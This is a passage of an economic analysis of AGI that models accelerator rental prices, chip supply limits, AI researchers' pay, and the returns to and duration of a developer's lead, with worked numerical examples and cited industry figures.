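as long as this is more than the cost of power and hosting. With an elasticity of 2 and ten copies per accelerator, there are 200 million copies and their work sells for $7.07 an hour, but each accelerator brings in ten times that, or $70.71. More efficient software therefore makes the hardware dearer when demand is elastic. At an elasticity of 1 the rent stays at $5.00 however efficient the software is, and below 1 it falls. The benchmarks in the first table, from 0.24 to 55 copies per accelerator, give rents of $11 to $166 at an elasticity of 2. So a disagreement about copies that spans a factor of more than 200 becomes a disagreement about rent that spans a factor of 15.

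This result holds only if developers' models are equally good. If one developer has a lead, and its rivals can earn only $6.00 an hour on each accelerator, the leader has to pay just over $6.00 to outbid them. It keeps the rest of what it earns on each accelerator for as long as the lead lasts.

### Byrnes's puzzle

Any rent above $2.00 gives the owner of a new accelerator more than the ordinary 10 per cent return, so investors have a reason to build more. If the cost of building stays the same, they stop when the rent falls back to $2.00, which takes 50 million accelerators at an elasticity of 1 and 2.5 billion at an elasticity of 2. So in the long run the rent depends on the cost of the hardware and no longer on the value of the work.

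Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2025 that people tend to pick one of two answers about the price of AGI and forget the other. The first is that the chips that run AGI should stay expensive. Economists have good evidence that skilled people keep finding useful things to do as their numbers grow, and AGI will too if it can do what ambitious, skilled people do. The second is that AGI should become cheap, because chips are manufactured goods, and economists also have good evidence that these get cheaper as firms learn to make more of them.

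Byrnes compared the problem with a sudden fourfold rise in demand for socks. Socks would cost more for some weeks or months, until manufacturers had built new factories, and would then return to roughly their old price. With AGI, demand might keep growing while manufacturers built the factories, because more copies of the AGI could start more businesses and find more uses for further copies. Byrnes concluded that the price at any moment depends on whether supply or demand is growing faster. He also thought that anyone who accepted both principles would have to expect the economy to grow by more than 100 per cent a year, far faster than past growth would lead economists to expect.

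Some readers replied that "expensive" and "cheap" are meaningless without saying what the price is measured in. Chips can fall in price and still become more expensive relative to other goods if those goods fall further. This is a fair point about living standards, but it doesn't settle who earns what from the hardware. That depends on the ratio of rent to cost, which is about eleven ($22.36 to $2.00) whatever unit both are measured in.

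Old AI is already cheap and the newest AI expensive, and another reader expected this to continue. That works for models, but an old accelerator can become more valuable when a good model appears, because it can often run a newer and better model than the ones its first owner bought it for.

A third group argued that AGI must end up cheap because the human brain runs on so little energy. Byrnes himself guessed that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at 2025 prices. But a low cost brings down the price only if manufacturers can produce enough at that cost. Byrnes imagined a witch who destroyed nearly all the world's chips and let factories make only one a day. Buyers would then bid each chip up to the value of its best use, however little it cost to make or run.

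If the stock of accelerators triples every year and the elasticity of demand is 2, the rent falls by 42 per cent a year, from $22.36 to $2.48 after four years. For the rent to stay at $22.36, the amount buyers would pay for any given number of copies would have to rise by 73 per cent a year. New industries might raise demand that fast for a while, but that pace would be hard to sustain.

Byrnes's AGI also operates robots, so it could help build the chip factories. Early AGI could design a better factory, but people would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines, so the supply of chips would grow more slowly than Byrnes had in mind. Demand would probably grow more slowly too, since many of the new businesses would need physical work.

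### Where returns on computing hardware end up

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks before any hardware exists to do them. It treats computing hardware as capital useful only for those tasks.

At first people do all the work. A new unit of computing replaces a worker, so it earns what the worker earned. Investors put all their money into computing because nothing else pays as well. As hardware replaces more people, the displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs, so wages fall, and the return on computing falls with them.

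Eventually machines do all the newly automated tasks. From then on, an extra unit of computing competes only with other machines, and its return drops sharply. Wages start to recover, because each further unit makes the remaining human work more valuable. The return on computing keeps falling until it matches the return on other investments, after which investors spread their money across all kinds of capital again.

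In Korinek and Suh's model, the excess return disappears because anyone can turn savings into more computing hardware. That is a sound reason to expect it to disappear eventually, but the model leaves out factories that take years to build and suppliers with a monopoly on a vital machine. Korinek and Suh acknowledge that the adjustment may last a long time.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that competition drives down the return on hardware and that lasting profit goes to whoever owns the trained model and the brand, because anyone can rent broadly similar accelerators. This is plausible once hardware is plentiful, if good models are still rare, but not while several owners of equally good models are competing for scarce chips.

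### How quickly manufacturers can respond

An accelerator needs a processor, fast memory and advanced packaging to join them, and production can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these. TSMC makes nearly all the processors, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

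Processor production has more room to shift towards AI than memory or packaging does. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. If AI companies outbid the makers of phones and laptops, TSMC could switch more of its factories to AI chips fairly soon, but memory firms and packagers would have to build new capacity. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, judged in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint and that new capacity takes years.

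Dwarkesh Patel asked why money doesn't solve this faster. He calculated that about $6 billion of factories and tools can produce a gigawatt's worth of accelerators every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, as he estimated, the accelerators made in the first five years will have earned well over $1 trillion.

Dylan Patel agreed that the supply would grow, but said that suppliers along the chain are slow to learn how much demand is coming. ASML's machines need mirrors from the German optics firm Carl Zeiss. Earlier in 2026, he said, people at Zeiss did not think they would have to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, and now they do. He thinks even that is too few. An offer of $10 billion might change Zeiss's plans, but somebody would have to do the same for every other supplier, and he didn't expect that within the next two years. He forecasts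 that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. Computing per watt is also rising, so capacity would grow faster than those figures.

Power is a small part of the cost of running accelerators, but it causes much of the delay in adding more. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so the example's 20 million accelerators would need about 40 gigawatts. At a rent of $22.36, an owner could pay ten times the normal $0.40 for power and hosting and still make a very large profit. But paying more doesn't provide power immediately, because new power stations have to be built and buyers have to order turbines years ahead. Dylan Patel described people buying turbines just to resell them to data centres.

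Long contracts slow the change in prices further. Lenders usually want to see a signed commitment from a customer before they finance a data centre. BCG reports that customers had committed to about 92 per cent of new capacity before it was built, mostly at fixed rates. AI developers with fixed-rate contracts would keep paying the old rent after AGI arrived, and could sublet their accelerators at the new price if the contracts allowed it.

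### Paying for AGI before it arrives

When AGI arrives in the example, no owner would sell an accelerator for $40,000. Suppose again that the stock of accelerators triples every year, so that the rent starts at $22.36 and falls by 42 per cent a year. At a 10 per cent discount rate, four years of that income are worth roughly $250,000. If the rent never fell, they would be worth about $600,000, so buyers who ignored the coming growth in supply would pay more than twice what an accelerator was worth.

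Buyers who correctly anticipate AGI will pay more for hardware before it arrives. If everyone knows that AGI will arrive in two years, an accelerator sold today will earn $2.00 an hour until then and the high rents for the second half of its life, so it is already worth about $190,000. If there is a one-in-five chance of AGI arriving on that date, and the accelerator is otherwise worth the usual $40,000, its price today should be about $70,000. Better chips would reduce all these figures, since a two-year-old accelerator has to compete with newer ones.

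The chip maker can charge the $70,000 immediately, and its suppliers can then raise their own prices. Much of the scarcity rent therefore goes to firms such as TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML before any AGI generates revenue.

Rents for immediate use need not rise before AGI arrives. An accelerator rented today can't run a model that doesn't exist yet, so its rent depends on today's uses. If investors build extra accelerators in advance, current rents may fall below $2.00 for a while, and owners will accept the loss because they expect to make it back later. The clearest signs that investors expect AGI would be high purchase prices compared with current rents, and contracts that charge more for later years than for the present one. Building early also lowers the eventual peak in rents, because more accelerators are ready when AGI arrives.

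### Prices in late 2026

Older accelerators normally get cheaper as better ones come out. The H100 followed that pattern until late 2025 and then reversed it.

| Accelerator | Date | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early 2024 | About $8 |
| H100 | Late 2025 | $1.96 |
| H100 | April 2026 | $2.64 |
| H100 | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| B200 | 28 November 2026 | $9.52 |
| B300 | 28 November 2026 | $10.85 |

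The first three prices come from BCG. The October figure is an index of actual transactions from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which found a higher median advertised price of $3.53. The H100, a four-year-old design, had become 40 per cent more expensive to rent in about a year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices for two newer Nvidia accelerators, the B200 and B300. Implied prices are a less direct measure than transactions. A B200 is rated for about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it rents for about three and a half times as much. Buyers seem willing to pay extra for its larger and faster memory.

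Capacity that a developer can use immediately costs much more than capacity bought through large contracts. Dylan Patel puts the usual contract price at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, or about $2.30 to $3.40 an hour per accelerator if each draws 2,000 watts. SpaceX, which had built data centres before signing up a customer, charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt, or $5.70 to $9.10 an hour per accelerator. Patel said SpaceX would recover all of its investment within a year. This is much like the short-run case in the example, but with a smaller gap between rent and cost.

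Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, or about $11.40 an hour per accelerator. Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that a developer could sell computing for four times what it had paid, since competition for chips should close the gap. Dylan Patel answered that most of the capacity was under contract before it was built. The developer also keeps less than the fourfold gap implies, because not all of its hardware serves customers. If only 40 per cent does, the $50 million earned by each of those megawatts has to cover two and a half megawatts, which cost about $31 million at the middle of the usual price range. Some of the gap also reflects Anthropic's lead over developers with weaker models, who can't afford to bid as much.

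He expects most computing to rent for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. Sellers who thought early AGI was likely within a contract's term would be foolish to lock in that price for several years unless their lenders forced them to. By his account, lenders often do, so the low contract prices are only weak evidence of what sellers expect.

The shortage has already raised prices further up the supply chain. He said that memory makers had raised their prices very quickly while TSMC had raised its prices very slowly, and that the memory makers now capture more of the value. According to Epoch, demand from AI also made memory more expensive for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

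Nvidia was charging far more than its production costs well before this. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 shows a gross margin of 75 per cent. At that margin, a $40,000 accelerator would cost about $10,000 to make, leaving about $30,000. Some of that pays for designing the next chip, and some is scarcity rent. If competition pushed the purchase price down to $10,000, the cost-based rent in the example would fall from $2.00 an hour to about $0.80.

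## Pricing the researchers who build it

Finishing a month before its rivals is worth a great deal to a developer, because during that month it can sell its model's work for far more than the hardware costs. Suppose the developer has contracted for 2 million accelerators, a tenth of the stock in the example, at $2.00 an hour each, and that the elasticity of demand is 2. It can then sell the work of its 2 million copies at $70.71 an hour each. After paying for the hardware, it keeps $68.71 an hour per copy, or about $100 billion in a month of 730 hours.

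Elasticity matters less here than for hardware rents, because a developer without rivals can choose how many copies to run. If the elasticity were 1 or less, the developer would do best to run only a million copies at $100 an hour, the price set by human workers, and a month would still be worth about $72 billion.

If 1,000 researchers together bring the model forward by that month, they add an average of $100 million each. The developer could pay each of them that much and be no worse off than if it had finished a month later without them. But, as with accelerators, the developer only has to outbid the next-highest bidder, so pay approaches $100 million only if a rival would gain as much from hiring the same people.

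The average also overstates what most individual researchers are worth if the first few hundred account for most of the time saved. Suppose 900 of the thousand would have saved 29 of the 30 days without the others. The last hundred then save one more day, worth $3.3 billion, or $33 million per researcher.

Developers can bid up researchers' pay without any of them gaining a lead. If each hires another thousand researchers and finishes a month sooner, the gaps between them stay the same, but a developer that hired nobody would have fallen behind.

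### What employers have offered

In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to hire leading researchers for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, received an offer of about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that account inaccurate. The Journal put OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 at an average of about $1.5 million per employee.

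In the example, a month of lead is worth $100 billion, so an hour is worth $137 million. Bringing AGI forward by two hours would more than cover Deitke's package, and eleven hours would cover Tulloch's.

These offers are weak evidence that Meta expected AGI, because its existing business could justify them. Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. A researcher who raised that revenue by 0.05% would bring in about $80 million a year, more than Deitke's offer averaged per year.

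### What raises and lowers researchers' pay

Few people have the skills to build AGI. In 2023 Shulman estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of people worked on AI research, and thought only some of them were developing new methods. Training more researchers takes years, and they learn much of what they need to know by working on large training runs, which only a few companies carry out.

Pay also rises with the amount of computing each researcher directs. A researcher whose experiments occupy 2,000 accelerators uses $35 million of hardware time a year at $2.00 per accelerator-hour. If a better researcher gets 10 per cent more out of the same machines, that gain alone is worth $3.5 million a year. At the short-run rent of $22.36, it is worth $39 million, so a chip shortage makes researchers who use chips efficiently more valuable.

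The premium for knowing a training method shrinks as the knowledge spreads. One of only five researchers who know how to make the method work can ask for a large part of what it is worth. Once those five have changed jobs or published a paper, rival developers can use the method too, and the original developer's lead shrinks along with the premium. The first rival to hire one of the five might pay a lot to catch up, but the next would pay less because it could choose among more people who know the method.

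Automated researchers could lower human researchers' pay much further, though they may raise it first. While AI can do only part of the job, a person with good judgement becomes more productive by directing many copies at once. Once a copy can do the whole job equally well, the developer can replace the person with a copy whose time it would otherwise sell. In the example, selling one hour less loses the developer $70.71 but slightly raises the price of all its other hours, so the net loss is about $35. At that rate, a year of human work (2,000 hours) would be worth roughly $71,000 to the developer.

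Researchers who foresaw this would know their high pay might last only a few years, so they would have good reason to ask for large payments up front or for shares in the developer.

### When experiments run short of computing

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes accelerators. If ten times as many researchers share the same accelerators, they can plan experiments more carefully and analyse the results sooner, but they can't run ten times as many experiments of the same size.

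Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this a central objection to forecasts of runaway AI progress in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They observe that, of the kinds of software they studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both computing for experiments and efficiency, each rising three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it is little evidence of how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

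That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between researchers and computing. The table uses the same kind of production function as Barnett's model of remote work, with equal weights on the two inputs and a fixed amount of computing. Each entry is the pace of research as a multiple of its starting pace.

| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
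| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and equipment in US manufacturing. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and factories are a poor guide to it. But if 0.7 is about right, an unlimited supply of free researchers would speed up progress only fivefold until somebody built more chips. Going from 10 times as many researchers to 100 times as many would raise the pace by about 55 per cent. This applies to both humans and copies, so a developer short of computing power might pay $100 million for its best researcher and have little use for another thousand average ones.

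OpenAI's own records suggest that computing is already scarce. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company said that computing limits its progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August it had restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, for security reasons. The accelerators assigned to one kind of experiment on Astra fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by running experiments on other models, so they evidently had plenty of other uses for the hardware.

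An OpenAI survey published in November also suggests that the company's researchers can spare colleagues more easily than computing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing, to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about two-thirds more productive. The question was hypothetical, though, so the researchers did not have to make these cuts.

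Automated researchers might get around part of the limit by designing smaller experiments or making training more efficient. How far this would work is uncertain, because methods that succeed in small models often fail in large ones.

### Copies that developers keep for research

In 2021 Shulman told Yudkowsky that AI able to do most of the work he had listed would make the wages of AI and hardware researchers "super high". Much of the AI's labour would therefore go into improving AI. For example, a developer would have a copy work on the next model instead of checking contracts if it gained more that way.

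Shulman expects research to pay so well because computing has improved faster than its research workforce has grown. In data he discussed in 2023, computing performance per dollar rose about a millionfold while the workforce grew 18-fold, so each doubling of the workforce came with nearly five doublings of performance. If AI copies did the research, each doubling of performance would also roughly double the number of researchers. He thought software would matter more at first because developers can use better software immediately on every accelerator they have, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards.

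In the example, suppose the developer with 2 million copies moves half of them to research. The price of the remaining copies' work rises from $70.71 to $100 an hour, and yearly revenue falls from $1.24 trillion to $876 billion, a loss of about $30 billion a month. If a month of lead is worth $100 billion, the move is profitable as long as each month of research by the million copies extends the lead by more than about nine days.

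If all developers together diverted half of the 20 million copies, the market for AGI's work would shrink from $3.9 trillion a year to $2.8 trillion. Diverting nine-tenths would reduce it to $1.2 trillion. At an elasticity of 1, revenue would stay at $876 billion however many copies they diverted.

The diverted work would hardly appear in GDP either. Statisticians count research as investment, but they value a firm's in-house research at cost. A million copies at $2.00 an hour would add $17.5 billion a year to measured investment, even though the developer had given up more than $360 billion in sales to employ them. Early AGI's sales and its effect on GDP could therefore greatly understate its value to developers.

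Shulman added that earlier systems, too weak to fully automate AI research, would have weaknesses that also limited them in other industries. Revenue could be low at first because AI wasn't good enough, then grow more slowly than its abilities because developers had better uses for it than selling it. He still expected AI to create a lot of economic value before it reached human level. Yudkowsky instead expected GDP to continue much as usual until shortly before AI ended the world.

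Human researchers may be diverted too. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that the best people will concentrate on abilities that speed up AI research. For a year or two, public models would then be worse at tasks such as teaching and writing fiction than they could have been.

### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett think AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs, both before and after it can automate research. In the Epoch AI article, they start from the small part that formal research has played in past growth. Privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. They double that to allow for publicly funded research, which brings the total to about a fifth of the 1.9 per cent yearly growth in output per hour worked. Investment in buildings and equipment accounted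 for about half of that 1.9 per cent. Much of the remainder came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

They also estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. Even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, they say, its effect would still be half that of labour. Employers spend far more on ordinary work than on research, so automating ordinary work looks more valuable.

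This is good evidence about the total value of the two kinds of work, but a developer placing its next copy needs to know where one more copy would add more value. Erdil and Barnett estimate that spending on labour in general is about 20 times spending on research labour. If labour's effect on output is only five times that of research labour, an extra dollar of research labour adds about four times as much to output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. The advantage would shrink as more copies moved into research, and past statistics can't show how quickly.

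Firms keep only part of the value of their research because other firms copy the results. Barnett used this point in an Epoch AI podcast to question whether AI companies would run a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Even if biological research were worth far more than biologists earn, he argued, Anthropic would collect little of that value and would therefore devote little computing to it. The argument works well for biology but is much weaker for a developer's research on its own models, because the developer can use the results immediately and keep most of the gain while its lead lasts.

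Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before it automates most other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, which include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. By the time AI could do the rest, they argue, it could also do most ordinary jobs. But AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so automating it need not depend on robots, although AI would still have to manage long projects and choose which experiments to run.

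Their strongest argument against a research boom is the shortage of computing. With σ at 0.7, moving copies into research would soon become unprofitable, and developers would go back to selling the work of most of the 20 million copies. The market would stay close to $3.9 trillion. With σ at 1 or above, developers might keep millions of copies out of the market for years.

### How much research AI does now

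In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Emberson found the same rapid growth in a longer series in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The October median happens to be what one copy in the example earns by working 24 hours at $100 an hour. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so the company's own costs were probably lower.

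*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. That is equivalent to about two copies running around the clock for each researcher, but the figure measures only how long the agents ran.

Success rates are more informative.

| Research task at OpenAI | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
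|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

The rates count only tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes notes that part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The large gap between the last two rows means a team could already leave most monitoring to agents but would still need engineers for other parts of the same project.

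Agents do much worse when the research question is open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had thousands of dollars of computing and did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

AI has contributed more to problems where it can measure success directly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which AI systems helped with four of the recent improvements. Humans made some of the deeper ones, including a new way of adjusting the model during training that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. On a separate task, an AI system made a piece of code used in protein research more than 15 per cent faster than the best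 human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best humans', "but executed better".

Agents that can carry out ideas but seldom have good ones should raise the pay of people who do, at least for a while. OpenAI's researchers complained to the company about their agents' judgement, and they credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

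Some evidence already suggests that AI is speeding up research as a whole. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This counts against Erdil and Barnett's observation that earlier tools that automated parts of research brought only small gains. The evidence is uncertain because METR had no comparison group working without AI, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research that agents still do badly.

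## Calculating the return on a training run

A developer pays for a training run before it knows how long its model will go unmatched. To judge whether the run is worth the money, it can compare the cost with what it expects to earn during its lead and afterwards:

G = D × (p − r) × h + S − C

G is the developer's gain, valued on the day the model goes on sale. An hour of a copy's work sells for p and an accelerator rents for r an hour, so the margin on each hour is p − r. The developer sells h hours of work across all copies during its lead. D is a discount factor, a little below 1 because money that arrives later is worth less. S is the present value of any margin the developer still earns after rivals catch up, and C is the cost of the training run and the research behind it.

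Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on the run and the research, rents 2 million accelerators and leads for six months. Each copy works 4,380 hours, so the developer sells 8.76 billion hours. With an elasticity of demand of 2, each hour sells for $70.71. If the developer contracted for its accelerators at $2.00 an hour, its margin is $68.71 an hour, or $602 billion in all. After paying the $50 billion, it gains about $550 billion. This assumes S is zero and leaves out discounting, which would take off about $14 billion at 10 per cent a year.

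On these terms the developer recovers its $50 billion in about 15 days, and even a $500 billion run would pay. The rent matters much more. Setting G to zero gives the break-even rental price:

r = p − (C − S) ÷ (D × h)

The $50 billion comes to $5.71 for each hour sold, so the developer breaks even at a rental price of $65.00. If it has to pay its researchers an extra $10 billion, the break-even price falls by $1.14, to about $63.86.

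The $65.00 is the most the developer could pay if it had to rent all 2 million accelerators or none. If it could choose how many to rent, it would rent only one million at that price and sell their work for $100 an hour, the price set by human workers, and would still gain about $103 billion.

| Lead | Gain with rent at $2.00 | Break-even rental price | Break-even with $10 billion more for researchers |
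|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $50 billion | $36.46 | $29.61 |
| Six months | $552 billion | $65.00 | $63.86 |
| Two years | $2,358 billion | $69.28 | $69.00 |

A developer that expects to lead for only a month can't bid nearly as much for accelerators as one that expects to lead for six months. Going from six months to two years raises the break-even price by only $4.28, because the $50 billion is already a small part of the cost of each hour. The two-year gain is overstated, since discounting alone would reduce it by about $215 billion. Manufacturers would also have two years to make more accelerators, and rivals' models would improve and take some of the leader's customers, so the price would probably not stay at $70.71.

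After the lead ends, each dollar of hourly margin that remains on 2 million copies is worth $17.5 billion a year. A lasting margin of $2.85 an hour would therefore pay for a new $50 billion run every year.

When rivals catch up and all 20 million copies compete, the work sells for $22.36 an hour. A developer still paying $2.00 an hour for each accelerator makes $357 billion a year, but it could make about the same by subletting the accelerators to a rival. That income is a return on the cheap rental contract rather than on the training run, because the developer would have had it without training a model.

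### Who keeps the gain

The developer's customers pay it about $619 billion in six months. The table shows four ways of dividing that sum, in billions of dollars. The last column shows what customers save compared with paying $70.71 an hour.

| Situation | Accelerator owners | Training and research | Developer | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capable developer, with accelerators at $2.00 | 18 | 50 | 552 | 0 |
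| Equally able developers competing for accelerators | 569 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally able developers competing for researchers | 18 | 602 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals match the model at once and accelerators are plentiful | 18 | 50 | −50 | 602 |

If two developers could both build the model but only one block of 2 million accelerators is available, each will bid up to $65.00 an hour per accelerator. The winner gets the lead and an ordinary return, and the owners of the accelerators get the rest. If accelerators are easy to rent but only one team of researchers knows how to train the model, the team can ask for nearly the whole $552 billion.

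Developers can also waste the gain by racing. Suppose several each spend $50 billion, all have an equal chance of finishing first, and the losers can sublet their accelerators without a loss. Another developer will join as long as its chance of winning $602 billion is worth more than $50 billion. Entry stops at twelve developers, who together spend $600 billion to produce one lead. The winner still reports an enormous profit, so looking only at the winner can hide how little the developers gained as a group.

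A developer keeps most of the gain if nobody else can build the model. Even if it has to pay $6.00 an hour to outbid developers with weaker models, it gains about $517 billion. It also keeps the gain if it signed its contracts before the owners of accelerators understood that AGI was coming. Owners who correctly anticipated AGI would not sign at $2.00 for a period in which it was likely to arrive, so a developer can gain this way only if the owners failed to anticipate it.

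Governments might also take a share. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* lists conditions that must all hold for investors to profit from AGI and multiplies rough guesses at their odds to get an overall chance of 2 per cent. The guesses include a 20 per cent chance that investors pick the right developer and a 20 per cent chance that governments let them keep enough of the value. An investor could avoid the first problem by buying shares in all five leading developers, which would raise the overall chance to 10 per cent but spread the money more thinly. The risk from governments is harder to avoid, but they might take only part of the gain. An 80 per cent tax on the gain in the example would leave the developer $110 billion.

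### What decides how long a lead lasts

Secrecy delays rivals, and developers used to guard even their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) remarked that companies rarely share this kind of data.

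Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November. A developer's products are therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it is. But an unreleased model brings in no sales, so withholding it is profitable only if it helps with research or comes out before rivals have something similar.

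Imitation can be very cheap once the method is known. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan's article, according to which many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. At a fifth of its rated 8-bit speed, an H100 would need about 70 million hours for 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at $2.00 an hour, an amount many companies could afford.

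backslashN drew the worrying conclusion that watching the largest computing clusters may not slow the spread of advanced AI. In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the very strongest may have needed more. Even so, the figures suggest that knowing how to train a model is worth far more than the hardware time for the final run, so a lead could end soon after a few researchers left for a rival.

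Rivals can learn from a stronger model without knowing how its developer trained it. They can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. At $70.71 an hour, ten million hours of a copy's work would cost a rival $707 million, or 1.4 per cent of the cost of the original run. Nobody knows how many hours it would take to distil an early AGI, and the result might be worse than the original at long or unfamiliar jobs. Rivals need access to the answers, so they can't start until the leader begins selling the model's work. The leader could refuse to sell to them, but they might buy through other companies.

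Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, limit what a leader can charge even when they are worse than the leader's model. If accelerators are plentiful and an open model takes two hours at $2.00 an hour to do a job that the leader's model does in one, nobody will pay the leader more than $4.00 for that job. The leader can still charge $70.71 for work that the open model can't do. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, describes this kind of competition. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its large open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies now sell its output from servers in the United States. Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, built one of its own models on an earlier Kimi model, so it no longer has to buy all its AI from companies such as Anthropic.

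Leads may last longer if being ahead makes a developer faster. A leader with 2 million copies can put half of them to work on its next model, while its rivals still depend mainly on human researchers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not "close the loop", meaning use its AI to improve its AI. Anthropic added in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

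Some researchers doubt that software improvements can keep reinforcing each other without more hardware, because many new algorithms help mainly in large training runs. A method might improve efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a large one. Past progress would then owe more to growth in computing power than it seems to, and AI copies doing research on a fixed stock of accelerators would achieve less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for the size of their training runs to change much. The companies have not published the data needed to settle this.

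A leader can also give up its lead deliberately. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Rivals could catch up while the leader waited. In the example, each month of lost lead costs $100 billion, so a developer has a strong reason not to wait unless its rivals do too. Mowshowitz says Anthropic takes that position in its filing.

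### If every developer's AGI is the same

Farmers supply something everybody needs but usually earn ordinary profits, because one farm's wheat is much like another's. AGI developers could end up in the same position. They buy accelerators from the same few suppliers and train their models on much the same public text. Their models differ mostly because of their software, and early AGI could remove that difference too. Once several developers have systems that can do AI research, each will use them to improve its training methods and the code that runs its models. If there are only so many good methods to find, all the developers will eventually find equally good ones.

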